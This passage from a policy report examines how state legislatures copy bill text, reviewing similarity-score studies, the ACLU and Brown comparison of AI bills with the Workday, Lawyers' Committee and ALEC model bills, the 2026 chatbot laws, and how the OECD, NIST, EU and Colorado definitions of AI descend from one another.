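If a matching passage has an average cosine of 0.3 with the random sample, a raw score of 100 becomes 70. This avoids the work of labeling, but it assumes that common language is uninformative. Linder and colleagues include definitions of legal terms among the text they want to discount. In a collection of only AI bills, that could hide the copied definitions a researcher is looking for, because the more states copied a definition, the more it would resemble boilerplate.

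One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell copied policy from standard drafting language. A New Jersey bill on renewable energy and a North Carolina bill on a "facility" both make taxpayers spread a credit over five annual installments, in almost identical language. The pair scores 388. A Georgia bill has a similar passage but requires four installments, and its match with New Jersey's scores 110. One state may have copied another's energy policy, or drafters may have a standard way of writing tax credits. Changing "five" to "four" hardly affects the score, even though it changes how much taxpayers receive each year.

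Linder and colleagues also found that bills introduced by Republicans in different states were similar more often than those introduced by Democrats. About 0.66 percent of Republican bill pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs. They expected this because they see Republicans as a more unified ideological movement and Democrats as a coalition of separate interests. But a national group that gave the same bill to Republicans in twenty states would produce the same pattern, and the study compared bills only with one another, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The gap also disappeared for scores above 1,000 and returned above 5,000.

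### Who copied whom

The scores of 0.31 and 0.79 would be the same whichever side did the copying, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether Colorado's drafters copied the EU's text, the EU's drafters copied Colorado's, or both used another source.

The first step in working out which of two matching texts was copied from the other is to compare when other drafters could first have read each one, which may be long before it became law. Colorado's governor signed the state's act a few days before EU governments gave theirs final approval in May 2024, but drafts of the EU text had been public for months. Two texts may also match because they share a source, in this case probably the OECD's definition, which is older than either law.

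A researcher who has the suspected source text can often work out the order of copying. Suppose two legislatures start from the same 1,000-word model bill and each rewrites a tenth of it, choosing the passages independently. Each law will match the model in 900 words, but the two laws will match each other in about 810. If the second legislature instead copies the first one's law and rewrites a tenth of that, the second law will match the first in 900 words and the model in about 810. Real drafters don't choose passages at random, and many want to change the same unpopular clause, so the differences in overlap are rarely this clear.

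Shared mistakes can be better evidence of copying than a high similarity score, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) describes a Missouri bill that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a model bill by ALEC, the conservative group whose proposal Iowa Republicans used in their union law.

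The best evidence of copying is usually a record of the drafting itself. In March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly, emailed the legislature's legal staff a campus speech bill written by the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated." *You elected them to write new laws*, a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, described the email. A text comparison could have shown that the Wisconsin bill nearly duplicated Goldwater's, but not that Vos's office had sent Goldwater's text to the legal staff.

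### Do legislatures with fewer resources copy more?

Hansen and colleagues tested whether more "professional" legislatures, as political scientists call those with more staff, longer sessions and higher pay, copy less. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, such as school vouchers, bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors, and rules for recycling electronics. They calculated the cosine similarity between each state's law and every earlier state's law on the same policy, then kept the highest score, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their statistical model first estimated whether a state would adopt the policy and then how similar its text would be.

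The average score was 63. The model predicted that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower than one in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. The data didn't fit one of the model's assumptions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a less demanding method. The estimated gap fell to about 13 points but remained statistically significant.

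The evidence that staff spending explains the difference is weaker. When the researchers considered staff spending alone, the gap between New Hampshire and California was associated with a 26-point difference in similarity. (The paper also reports 4.8 points for every extra $100,000 per legislator, but the decimal point seems misplaced, since a 26-point gap implies about 0.5.) When they considered staff spending, session length and pay together, only staff spending had a clear effect, and that was no longer statistically significant under the less demanding method. Hansen and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

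They also found that states adopting later borrowed more. They suggest that states settle on a common text after experimenting, which would fit the optimistic view that late adopters benefit from what others have learned. However, part of the increase may come from how they measured copying. The tenth state to adopt has nine earlier laws its text might resemble, while the second has only one, so the highest similarity score will tend to rise even if drafters behave the same way.

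Two laws can score high and still differ in important ways. Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law, which allows people to use deadly force in self-defense without retreating, scores 88 against Oklahoma's 2011 version. But Oklahoma's law substantially expands the protection by also covering people who use deadly force at work. The cosine score gives a rough idea of how much a drafter rewrote, so someone still has to read the differences.

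Similarity was roughly seven to ten points higher for the six policies on which an outside organization had published a model bill. ALEC, for example, had a model bill on asbestos lawsuits. Ohio and Oklahoma passed asbestos laws in 2013 and Wisconsin followed in 2014, so the study compares Wisconsin's text with the other two states' but not with ALEC's. If all three states used the model, the score will look like copying between states. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeated their analysis separately for policies with and without model bills. More professional legislatures had more original text in both groups, so model bills probably don't account for the main result.

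The 12 policies aren't a random sample, as the researchers say, and all of them spread to several states. The study also covers only laws that passed, so it leaves out copied bills that died in committee.

A follow-up study, *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020), extended the work to 18 policies and measured how complex each one was. States rewrote complex policies more than simple ones, and legislatures with more resources rewrote more on average. On complex policies, however, legislatures with few resources rewrote about as much as those with more, although Hansen and Jansa had expected the gap to be widest there.

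That result complicates the idea that a small legislature will copy whatever it doesn't have the staff to understand. Perhaps complex bills need more changes to fit a state's existing laws and agencies, or attract more lobbyists asking for exemptions. Many AI bills are long and technical, so even small legislatures may rewrite them. But none of the policies dates from after 2014, and a rewritten bill isn't necessarily better than the original.

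### Bills written by business and advocacy groups

In separate studies, Linder, Hansen and their colleagues looked for similar text in different states and had to guess at the source. Hertel-Fernandez began with a known source, using an internal ALEC scorecard that listed the bills each state had enacted from the group's models in 1995. The scorecard listed 231 bills, including 21 in Virginia and 12 in Arkansas, while the median state enacted three. Because ALEC had an interest in exaggerating its success, Hertel-Fernandez checked the entries for ten states and matched nearly all of them to actual legislation.

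In those ten states, ALEC models accounted for an average of 15 percent of the bills that a legislator introduced or sponsored. The median was 3 percent, so a minority of heavy users raised the average. Legislators who led no committees relied on ALEC for a predicted 17 percent of their bills, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent versus 10 percent. About 36 percent of non-Republican legislators also introduced or sponsored ALEC bills.

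Hertel-Fernandez reasonably treats committee posts as a sign of access to staff and expertise, but committee leaders also differ from junior members in other ways. For example, they may have less need to attract attention by introducing bills. The scorecard covers only one year, and the study includes no liberal group comparable to ALEC. The data also show whether a bill was based on a model, but not how much of the model's wording survived.

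Mary Kroeger, by contrast, found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills, according to LSE's summary of this research, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*. She agrees with Hertel-Fernandez that conservatives use them more. Some of the conflict may come from the difference between introducing bills and passing them. In 1995, legislators in California, which has a large legislative staff, introduced 41 ALEC bills, the second-highest number in the country, but the state ranked near the bottom for enactments. A well-staffed legislature may produce many copied bills and then reject or rewrite most of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hertel-Fernandez found that junior members also relied more on ALEC for the bills they introduced.

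Model bills written by business groups account for a small share of all legislation. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They trained software to recognize bills that shared specific language or underlying concepts with the proposals. They estimate that 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8 percent of the total) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7 percent) came from the proposals. Matching on concepts helps the software find reworded bills, but it also raises the risk of counting bills from legislators who had a similar idea on their own.

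The 2019 investigation by USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic covered more organizations and used a stricter standard. Reporters compared known model bills with nearly one million bills from the states and Congress over eight years. They found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copies, of which more than 2,100 became law. Industry and conservative groups wrote most of the models, but liberal groups wrote some too. The copies were about 1 percent of the bills examined, but this probably understates the influence of model bills, because the software missed bills that used a model's idea in different words and the reporters could only search for models they had.

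In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity searched for identical phrases without starting from a list of model bills. It found them in tens of thousands of bills and traced the origins of the language in dozens. This kind of search can uncover sources nobody knew to look for, but much of the work comes afterward, when reporters have to separate ordinary legal phrases from borrowed policy.

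The investigation also shows why a sponsor's name is poor evidence of who chose a bill's text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, but was the primary sponsor of only one. Members of Pennsylvania's House sign on to bills after reading short memos that need not include the bill's language or identify its author. Murt was surprised by the total and said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills. Studies that count every sponsor equally, as Hertel-Fernandez's does, will include some who never saw the text.

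Asking sponsors where a bill came from doesn't always reveal its source. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and about half knew that they had used a model. Twenty said either that they didn't know the source or that they had written at least part of the bill. Five insisted that the work was their own, even though several passages in each bill matched a model almost word for word.

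## Text comparisons of AI bills

The USA TODAY reporters could search only for model bills they already had, and the main text comparison of AI legislation has the same limit. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared three model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers came from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which released the report in January 2026. They found 25 close matches. One bill could match two models, so at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent, closely matched any of the three.

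### How the researchers chose and trimmed the bills

The team took its texts from Open States, a public database of legislation, and searched them for about 50 terms. It included bills that mentioned "artificial intelligence" even once. Bills that used only other terms, such as "facial recognition," generally had to use them at least four times or frequently relative to their length. This rule excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. The team also dropped about 89 budget bills, which cover too many subjects, and bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish. That left 1,564 bills from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress.

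Some odd documents still got through, including a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning a contest about agricultural issues. About 30 percent of the bills deal with task forces, and their drafters would have little use for a model bill on hiring software. The 1.4 percent is therefore a share of a very mixed collection.

Long bills caused another problem, because many of them mention AI in only a few sections. For the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words, the researchers kept the first 1,000 characters, plus the 1,000 characters before and the 2,000 after each AI term. The trimmed bills kept an average of 23 percent of their text. Trimming made sense for sorting bills by topic, but it's risky for detecting copies. If a drafter borrowed a page on penalties that never mentions AI, that page may have been cut before the comparison.

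### What the three model bills would do

The human resources software company Workday circulated its model bill privately among legislators, and the news site The Record made the text public in March 2024 in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The bill covers software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, but only if it is the "controlling factor" in the decision. Companies would assess the effects of their own tools without an independent audit, and workers could not sue under the bill.

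The *Online Civil Rights Act*, a model bill released by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in December 2023, would require much more of companies. It would ban discriminatory uses of AI and has a separate title on data security. It also calls for audits before a system's release, impact assessments afterward and a "duty of care" for those who build AI, according to TheHub.news' *Lawyers' Committee Debuts New Legislation Protecting Civil Rights*. The organization's president, Damon Hewitt, said legislators could adopt it "in whole, or at least in part."

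ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, which the conservative group finalized in August 2024, applies mostly to state regulators. It would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under the state attorney general to look for rules that hold back AI and for concrete harms that existing law fails to prevent. The office would list the state's existing AI rules and collect inventories of the AI that state agencies use, though agencies "may" compile these inventories and are not required to. It would also run a "Learning Laboratory," whose participants could get temporary relief from some penalties for up to 12 months, with one possible extension. The act would expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

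ALEC's model bill never defines artificial intelligence, and one of its opening clauses says that no consensus definition exists. Like the wrong citation that Missouri legislators copied, two incorrect cross-references in the model bill could help in tracing copies. The definition of "Learning Laboratory" cites Section 4 for the program, which is in Section 6. The definition of "regulatory mitigation agreement" cites Section 6 instead of Section 8.

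### Which bills matched

Pham and colleagues counted a bill as a match if at least ten sentences from a piece of model legislation appeared in it nearly word for word. Each sentence had to be at least ten words long and score at least 80 percent on a form of fuzzy matching.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
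| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The closest match was the federal AI Civil Rights Act, a Senate bill from September 2024. The researchers plotted every sentence of the bill against every sentence of the Lawyers' Committee model. Two identical texts would produce a straight diagonal line, and these two nearly did. The line broke at the model's title on data security, which the Senate bill leaves out. The plot can't show why, but the sponsors may have wanted to leave data security to a privacy bill or to have one less thing to argue about.

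This match is a useful check on the method because nobody doubted the connection. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), a summary of findings by Pham and colleagues, states that the model explicitly served as the bill's foundation. Both the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU had endorsed the bill. Software that catches a nearly complete copy may still miss a bill that borrows two important paragraphs.

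Some of the other matches probably don't show anyone copying from the model. Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee text, which came out only that December. The organization's *Online Civil Rights Act Highlights and Summary of Key Provisions* (2023) explains that the model's drafters surveyed existing proposals and adopted concepts from them. The older bills may have been sources for the model, or may have drawn on the same sources. Three bills from 2023 also match Workday's text. Pham and colleagues say they don't know whether those bills influenced Workday or whether legislators already had the company's draft.

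A bill's introduction date also may not show when the matching sentences were added. The team compared only the latest version of each bill, and some legislatures carry bills over from one year to the next. A legislator could have introduced a bill in early 2023 and added the matching sentences in 2024.

ALEC's model may have copied Utah's law too, rather than the reverse. Utah's 2024 AI act became law months before ALEC finished its text. The state has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an "Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program," both named in the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The same names appear in ALEC's model. ALEC most likely turned Utah's law into a template for other states. If so, the matching text in Indiana, North Carolina and Texas may be partly copied from Utah's law.

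Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches, from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The opposition lasted into 2026, when *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, from the Communications Workers of America union, listed the "Workday Bills" under the heading "Bad Legislation to be aware of." However, a drop of four bills is small, and the 2025 count covers only part of the year. Drafters in 2025 could also start from Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which had the advantage of having passed.

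### Why Connecticut's bill fell short

The Record had linked six state bills to Workday, including Connecticut's SB 2. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed The Record's findings and added an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835, but SB 2 did not reach their threshold. They don't explain why, and their later summary omits the exception.

The most likely reason is that the reporters and the software used different criteria. The Record looked for central passages, above all the "controlling factor" line, which appeared with slight changes in bills from at least six states. A bill can contain that line and a few others and still have far fewer than ten matching sentences. The two comparisons may also have used different versions of the bill. When The Record published its article, the sponsor, Senator James Maroney, said the bill was still being refined, while Pham and colleagues used the last version available.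 If that version had more than 5,000 words, trimming may have removed some of the shared text.

In this case the reporters' conclusion is the better guide to influence, because Maroney told The Record that Workday executives had sent him the model and that he had considered its ideas. The software's result is also correct, but it only measures whether much of the model's wording survived.

A high score can also hide an important change. Workday's passage on what the bill covers ends with "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision." If a legislator changed "the controlling" to "a substantial," the rule would cover many more tools, because software often influences a decision without controlling it. But the passage is about 130 characters long, so the edited version would still score roughly 90 percent. The comparison software would report a match even though the legislator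 had rewritten the most disputed part of the model.

The ten-sentence rule also affects long and short models differently. Pham and colleagues use the same threshold for all three models and describe it as stricter for the longest, the Lawyers' Committee model. That is right if the concern is chance matches, because a long text has more sentences that could resemble something by accident. But ten sentences are a smaller share of a long model than of a short one, so by that measure the rule is less strict for the long model.

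### Repetition within states

Measuring how often legislators copy one another requires comparing their bills with each other, not just with a few chosen models. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech dissertation from August 2025, compared the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was within individual states, where legislators reintroduced old bills in later sessions or filed duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states sometimes used similar rhetoric, but Kim found only limited reuse of text across both states and sessions. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026 that also covers more than 600 bills from those years, reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

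Some text repeats within a state because most bills die when a session ends, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to file the text under a new number. Legislators also file the same bill in both chambers so that each can start work on it. Kim describes some duplication as symbolic, meaning that a legislator may file a bill partly to show concern about AI.

These habits make it hard to say what share of the similarity between bills comes from copying other states. Suppose a New York legislator copies a California bill and files it in both chambers in two successive sessions. The four New York bills form six similar pairs with one another and four with the California bill. A researcher who counts pairs would conclude that most of the similarity is within New York, even though all ten pairs exist because one legislator copied a bill from another state.

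Kim's collection is also fairly small. It covers nine years, whereas Pham and colleagues found more than twice as many state bills in a little over two. A narrower definition of an AI bill may give cleaner comparisons, but it could leave out privacy and employment bills, where AI wording also spreads.

A copied definition can matter a great deal, but it is usually too short to meet the ten-sentence test. The finding about definitions therefore deserves more weight than the word "rare" suggests.

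### Earlier evidence on adoption and voting

An older study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), looked for diffusion without comparing wording. It used the same event history method as the lottery study, with data from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which had identified 181 relevant bills from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 27 became law.

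Two of their variables measured diffusion. One recorded whether a bordering state had adopted an AI law by the previous year, and the other whether an ideologically similar state had. Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether a state adopted an AI law or whether its legislators proposed one. But states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was higher, perhaps because legislators didn't want to appear to promote a technology that might eliminate jobs.

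The diffusion estimate is too imprecise to rule out influence from neighboring states. In the main model, the estimated effect of a bordering state's law is 0.86 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.94. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a decrease of about 60 percent in the odds of adoption to a nearly fifteenfold increase. With so few laws and 15 explanatory variables, the model was unlikely to produce a more precise estimate.

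It also treats AI as a single policy. Utah passed a law in 2020 to create an AI partnership between its universities and private companies, and Colorado considered a bill in 2022 on how state agencies use facial recognition. Although the states are neighbors, neither text would help someone write the other.

In the voting results, the predicted chance of a yes vote on AI bills that protect consumers was 99.8 percent for Democrats and 84 percent for Republicans. The parties did not clearly differ on other AI bills, which were mostly about economic development. Templates that impose duties on companies may therefore spread mainly among Democratic states, which is consistent with the ACLU and Brown matches. All the state bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee model came from legislatures with Democratic majorities, and all four resembling ALEC's came from Republican ones. Workday's text appeared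 in both kinds of legislature, but Oklahoma's was the only Republican one.

### Is little AI legislation copied?

The 1.4 percent match rate isn't low by the standards of this research, although that figure and the word "rare" suggest at face value that most AI bills are original. Of the two large searches for model bills on every subject, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's found a rate of about 0.8 percent and USA TODAY's about 1 percent. One would expect model bills on AI to match a larger share of AI bills, but those two searches tested far more than three models.

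The share is higher among bills that could plausibly have used the models. Pham and colleagues used software to group the bills by topic and put 319 in a category on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, the main subject of the Workday and Lawyers' Committee models. If all 21 matches with those models belong in that category, they make up about 7 percent of it. This estimate is rough and includes the 2023 bills that may predate the models.

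Many other templates were available or soon would be. The Cicero Institute (2025), a think tank, wrote a model AI bill in February 2025, within the study period, but the researchers did not test it. By March 2026, ALEC was offering seven model policies on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The study also did not consider enacted laws as possible sources, though a drafter can copy Colorado's statute as easily as a lobbyist's draft.

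Newer templates make sources harder to tell apart. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a template from three consumer, privacy and children's groups, reuses language from enacted laws and proposed bills wherever possible.

The low figures mainly show that few bills before mid-April 2025 reproduced large parts of three particular documents. They are much weaker evidence of how often bills borrowed definitions or single clauses. They also don't show how much copied text became law, because the ACLU and Brown study counts introduced bills and doesn't report separately on those that passed. Kim found that AI bills were more likely to pass if they had more cosponsors and if their sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, so one copied bill with that support may matter more than several that never leave committee.

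### The laws of 2026

Chatbot bills became common only after both text comparisons ended, and copying now seems easiest to see in these bills. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with one that Oregon had just passed. All six shared Oregon's structure, but five also exempted chatbots inside another service, and all six limited legal action against companies and specified when the extra rules for children would apply.

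Those additions are stronger evidence of a common source than the resemblance to Oregon's bill. Six legislatures could have each found that bill independently, but they are less likely to have changed it in such similar ways without a shared source. The wording did vary across states. Hawaii's rules for minors applied when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, while Arizona's covered only "an account holder who is a minor."

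Several of these states went on to enact chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the dozen laws enacted by September shared themes but differed significantly in which products they covered and what they required. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* identifies three approaches to coverage and places Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest group. Three of those four states had bills on Transformer's list.

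These comparisons were made by hand, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published computational study of the wording of the year's enacted laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) comes closest in scale. It analyzed 276 enacted state AI laws and concluded that states share very similar concerns, but it compared the laws' subjects, not their wording. Only 33 of the laws, from 12 states, had rules specifically for AI developers or deployers.

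A text comparison could help settle where the chatbot laws came from. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington as largely modeled on California's SB 243, while Transformer's comparison places Hawaii's bill closer to Oregon's. Both could be right if Oregon adapted California's text and Hawaii adapted Oregon's, in which case Hawaii's law should share some wording with Oregon's that California's lacks.

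A study of copied bill text would have to follow the text from one bill to another. In March, Nebraska's chatbot bill, LB 1185, looked likely to die in committee. The state enacted chatbot rules anyway, through LB 525, a bill from the previous year. A researcher tracking only LB 1185 would have recorded it as a copied bill that failed.

New York's bill on frontier models first took a different approach from California's. According to IAPP, the governor then signed it on condition that a later amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law. Comparing the two original bills instead of the final wording would have missed most of the copying.

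## Definitions and thresholds traced clause by clause

Pham and colleagues counted a bill as a match only if it shared ten sentences with a model text, but a legal definition of AI usually takes one or two. Text that short is easier to trace by hand. A reader can compare dated versions and note which words each drafter kept, added or dropped. Some changes determine which software a law covers, but purely stylistic changes can be better clues to where a text came from.

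### The OECD's wording and its descendants

The OECD adopted its first definition of an AI system in May 2019, in a legally non-binding recommendation. The definition covered any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influence "real or virtual environments." A second sentence added that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy."

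*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most definitions in standards and regulations derive from the OECD's work. An OECD expert group had adapted its concepts from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it.

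Congress seems to have used two OECD texts to define AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The first sentence of the definition follows the OECD's 2019 recommendation almost word for word. The second describes a system that perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models and uses the models to formulate options, much as the OECD's expert group had. But the expert group allowed for models made "manually or automatically," while Congress wrote "in an automated manner." That may leave out older expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand.

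The table compares these texts with later ones, ending with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs named | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | "make" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy, in a second sentence |
| Federal AI initiative act, 2020 | "human-defined" | "make" | Same three | Neither |
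| NIST, January 2023 | "a given set" | "generate" | Same three | Autonomy, in a second sentence |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate | Adds content | Both, in a second sentence |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate | Same four | Both, inside the definition |
| Colorado, May 2024 | "any explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate | Same four, in alphabetical order | Neither |
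| California SB 53, 2025 | "explicit or implicit" | "infer" how to generate | None | Autonomy, inside the definition |

Sun and colleagues note that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework credits its definition of AI to both the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard. NIST dropped "human-defined" from the OECD's wording, so a system still needs objectives, but a person need not have set them. NIST also wrote "engineered or machine-based system," where "engineered" matches the technical standard's description of AI.

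The OECD revised its definition on November 8, 2023, and reissued the whole recommendation in May 2024, so some writers call it the 2024 definition. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed nine days before the revision, used the wording of the 2020 act.

Experts disagree about what the revision changed. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, prints legal definitions with commentary, including entries on the OECD family by Custis, Walker and colleagues. The revision added the word "content," which plainly covers chatbots and image generators. Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, argues that the 2020 federal wording can already cover them because generating text depends on prediction. But he wants Congress to add the word "generate," since others could read the older text more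 narrowly.

The verb "infers" is harder to interpret. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, thinks it excludes systems that follow hand-written rules, such as the early chatbot ELIZA. But she thinks the definition includes a traditional weather forecast, which uses physics equations to turn sensor readings into predictions. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the entry on Colorado's law, reads the verb as covering rule-based systems. A rule-based program for screening tenants would therefore meet the definition on Chowdhury's reading but not on Mitchell's.

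Mitchell also finds "implicit objectives" unclear. The phrase could mean goals that a system works out for itself, such as fetching bread when a person asks it to make a sandwich. On that reading, it helps to cover AI agents, which set many of their own intermediate goals. The phrase may cause less trouble in court than Mitchell fears, because a system qualifies whether its objectives are explicit or implicit.

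The EU AI Act follows the OECD's revised definition closely but makes autonomy a requirement. An AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy," a phrase that the OECD used in 2019 and later dropped. A company could therefore argue that a program with no autonomy is outside the Act. A lack of adaptiveness does not exclude a program, because the definition states only that a system "may" show it. The EU also influenced the OECD. Sun and colleagues point out that the OECD described its revision as meant to support alignment with definitions then under discussion in the EU.

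Colorado legislators introduced their AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205*, on April 10, 2024, five months after the OECD revised its definition. The bill keeps "infers," "content" and "explicit or implicit" but leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness, so a company can't avoid the law by arguing that its software has no autonomy. It also lists the outputs alphabetically, as "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations." This order doesn't affect who must comply, but it helps trace where later laws got their wording. Texas legislators used the same order, along with "any explicit or implicit objective," in the AI law they passed in 2025, but they left out most of the duties in Colorado's act.

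Comparing clauses can also show when a definition has been attributed to the wrong source. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* reports that nearly all state bills now rely on the OECD's definition, but it quotes wording like NIST's and describes Colorado's as nearly identical. Colorado's definition includes "infers," "implicit," "content" and "physical," none of which appear in NIST's. MultiState's broader claim that most state bills follow the OECD still seems right, with a few exceptions. One Georgia bill, for example, defined AI as a system that "emulates the capability of a person" to receive and use information.

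California's *SB 53* combines NIST's wording with the OECD's. It takes "engineered or machine-based system" from NIST, and "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infer" from the OECD's revision. It doesn't list kinds of output, so there is no dispute over whether a new kind belongs on the list.

### The clauses that limit a broad definition

A law can define AI broadly and still be narrow in scope. Kaminski explained in *Defining “AI”*, a slide presentation for Colorado legislators, that other parts of a law often limit what it covers. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, applied most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one.

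Drafters in other states kept this structure but changed the test. According to MultiState, a Massachusetts bill required only that a system "materially influence" a decision, while a Maryland bill required it to be the "principal basis." Suppose a program ranks job applicants and a manager then interviews the top ten. The Massachusetts bill and Colorado's act would probably both cover the program, since the ranking can change who gets the job. The Maryland bill might not, because the manager could say the interviews mattered most. The three texts could differ on this even if they defined AI identically.

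Colorado's act also has a long list of technologies, from calculators and spreadsheets to some customer-service chatbots, that are not high-risk unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A system that does neither isn't high-risk anyway, so the list does little besides reassure companies. Connecticut's 2025 proposal still copied most of it and added internal business systems, such as those for ordering office supplies.

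### The defense act's definition and Aspen Digital's four lineages

Another federal definition, older than any of these, is in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The act gives five descriptions of AI, and a system has to fit only one. One covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight," or that learn from experience. Two others cover systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems "designed to act rationally." The act also covers techniques such as machine learning, while the OECD defines only complete systems.

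The two definitions may have a common source. Russell and Norvig's textbook opens by sorting definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and whether they compare machines with humans or with an ideal of rationality. The defense act's wording resembles that scheme, but this doesn't show whether its drafters consulted the book.

Drafters often adopt the defense act's definition by reference. Congress did so in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and the White House budget office did so in a 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI. Walker calls these references incorrect because he regards the 2018 definition as outdated. But Congress chose the older definition in 2022, after it had passed the newer one, so this looks more like a failure to reconcile two statutes than a slip. If Congress rewrote the definition, it can also be unclear whether the laws that cite it would change.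 Courts often treat a reference to a specific section as adopting the text in force at the time, unless the legislature indicates otherwise.

Garcia and Tursman, who wrote the Aspen Digital handbook's introduction and timeline, sort legal definitions of AI into four lineages and find that existing and proposed laws almost always use a version of one:

- "Artificial intelligence," from the defense act, is the definition that drafters most often adopt unchanged by reference.
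- "AI system," from the OECD, describes what a system can do.
- "Automated decision system," from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill introduced in 2019, depends on a system's role in decisions instead of its technology. It needed no update when chatbots appeared.
- "General-purpose AI," from the EU AI Act and later policy, covers models that people can use for many different tasks.

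The handbook's contributors also interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters. They found strikingly similar definitions in laws with very different goals, and drafters often reused the wording wholesale, changed it lightly or combined it with other text. Those who reused a definition knew little about its first drafters' assumptions or the companion terms that had limited its scope. The interviews are useful because a law's text alone can't show what its drafter knew, but they support only a general finding and don't measure how often drafters copy without checking.

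### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The frontier laws combine several lineages, and they also rely on a number. Biden's October 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, required companies to report on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common estimate for language models is:

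training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text used for training. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

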